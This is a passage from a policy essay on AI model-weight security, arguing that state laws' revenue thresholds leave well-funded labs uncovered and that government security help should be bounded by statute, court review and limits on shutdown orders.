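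The revenue threshold also exempts laboratories that have billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell. Such a laboratory could train a model that intelligence agencies wanted, and neither state law would require it to have a plan for securing the weights. New York's original law defined large developers by computing power, which would have been a better guide to which models a thief might want.

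The risk of state control is the hardest objection to government help to answer, because the most effective kinds of help give the government the most power. Agencies that test a company's defences learn its weaknesses, and a government that owns the only SL5 site could decide which models run there and for whom. The Fable 5 order showed how quickly officials can act against a company without first publishing a standard it could have met. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law. Government powers over security should follow such a process too. A statute could let agencies inspect and test a developer's defences, forbid them to use what they learn for other purposes, and allow only a separate body, subject to court review, to order a model shut down.
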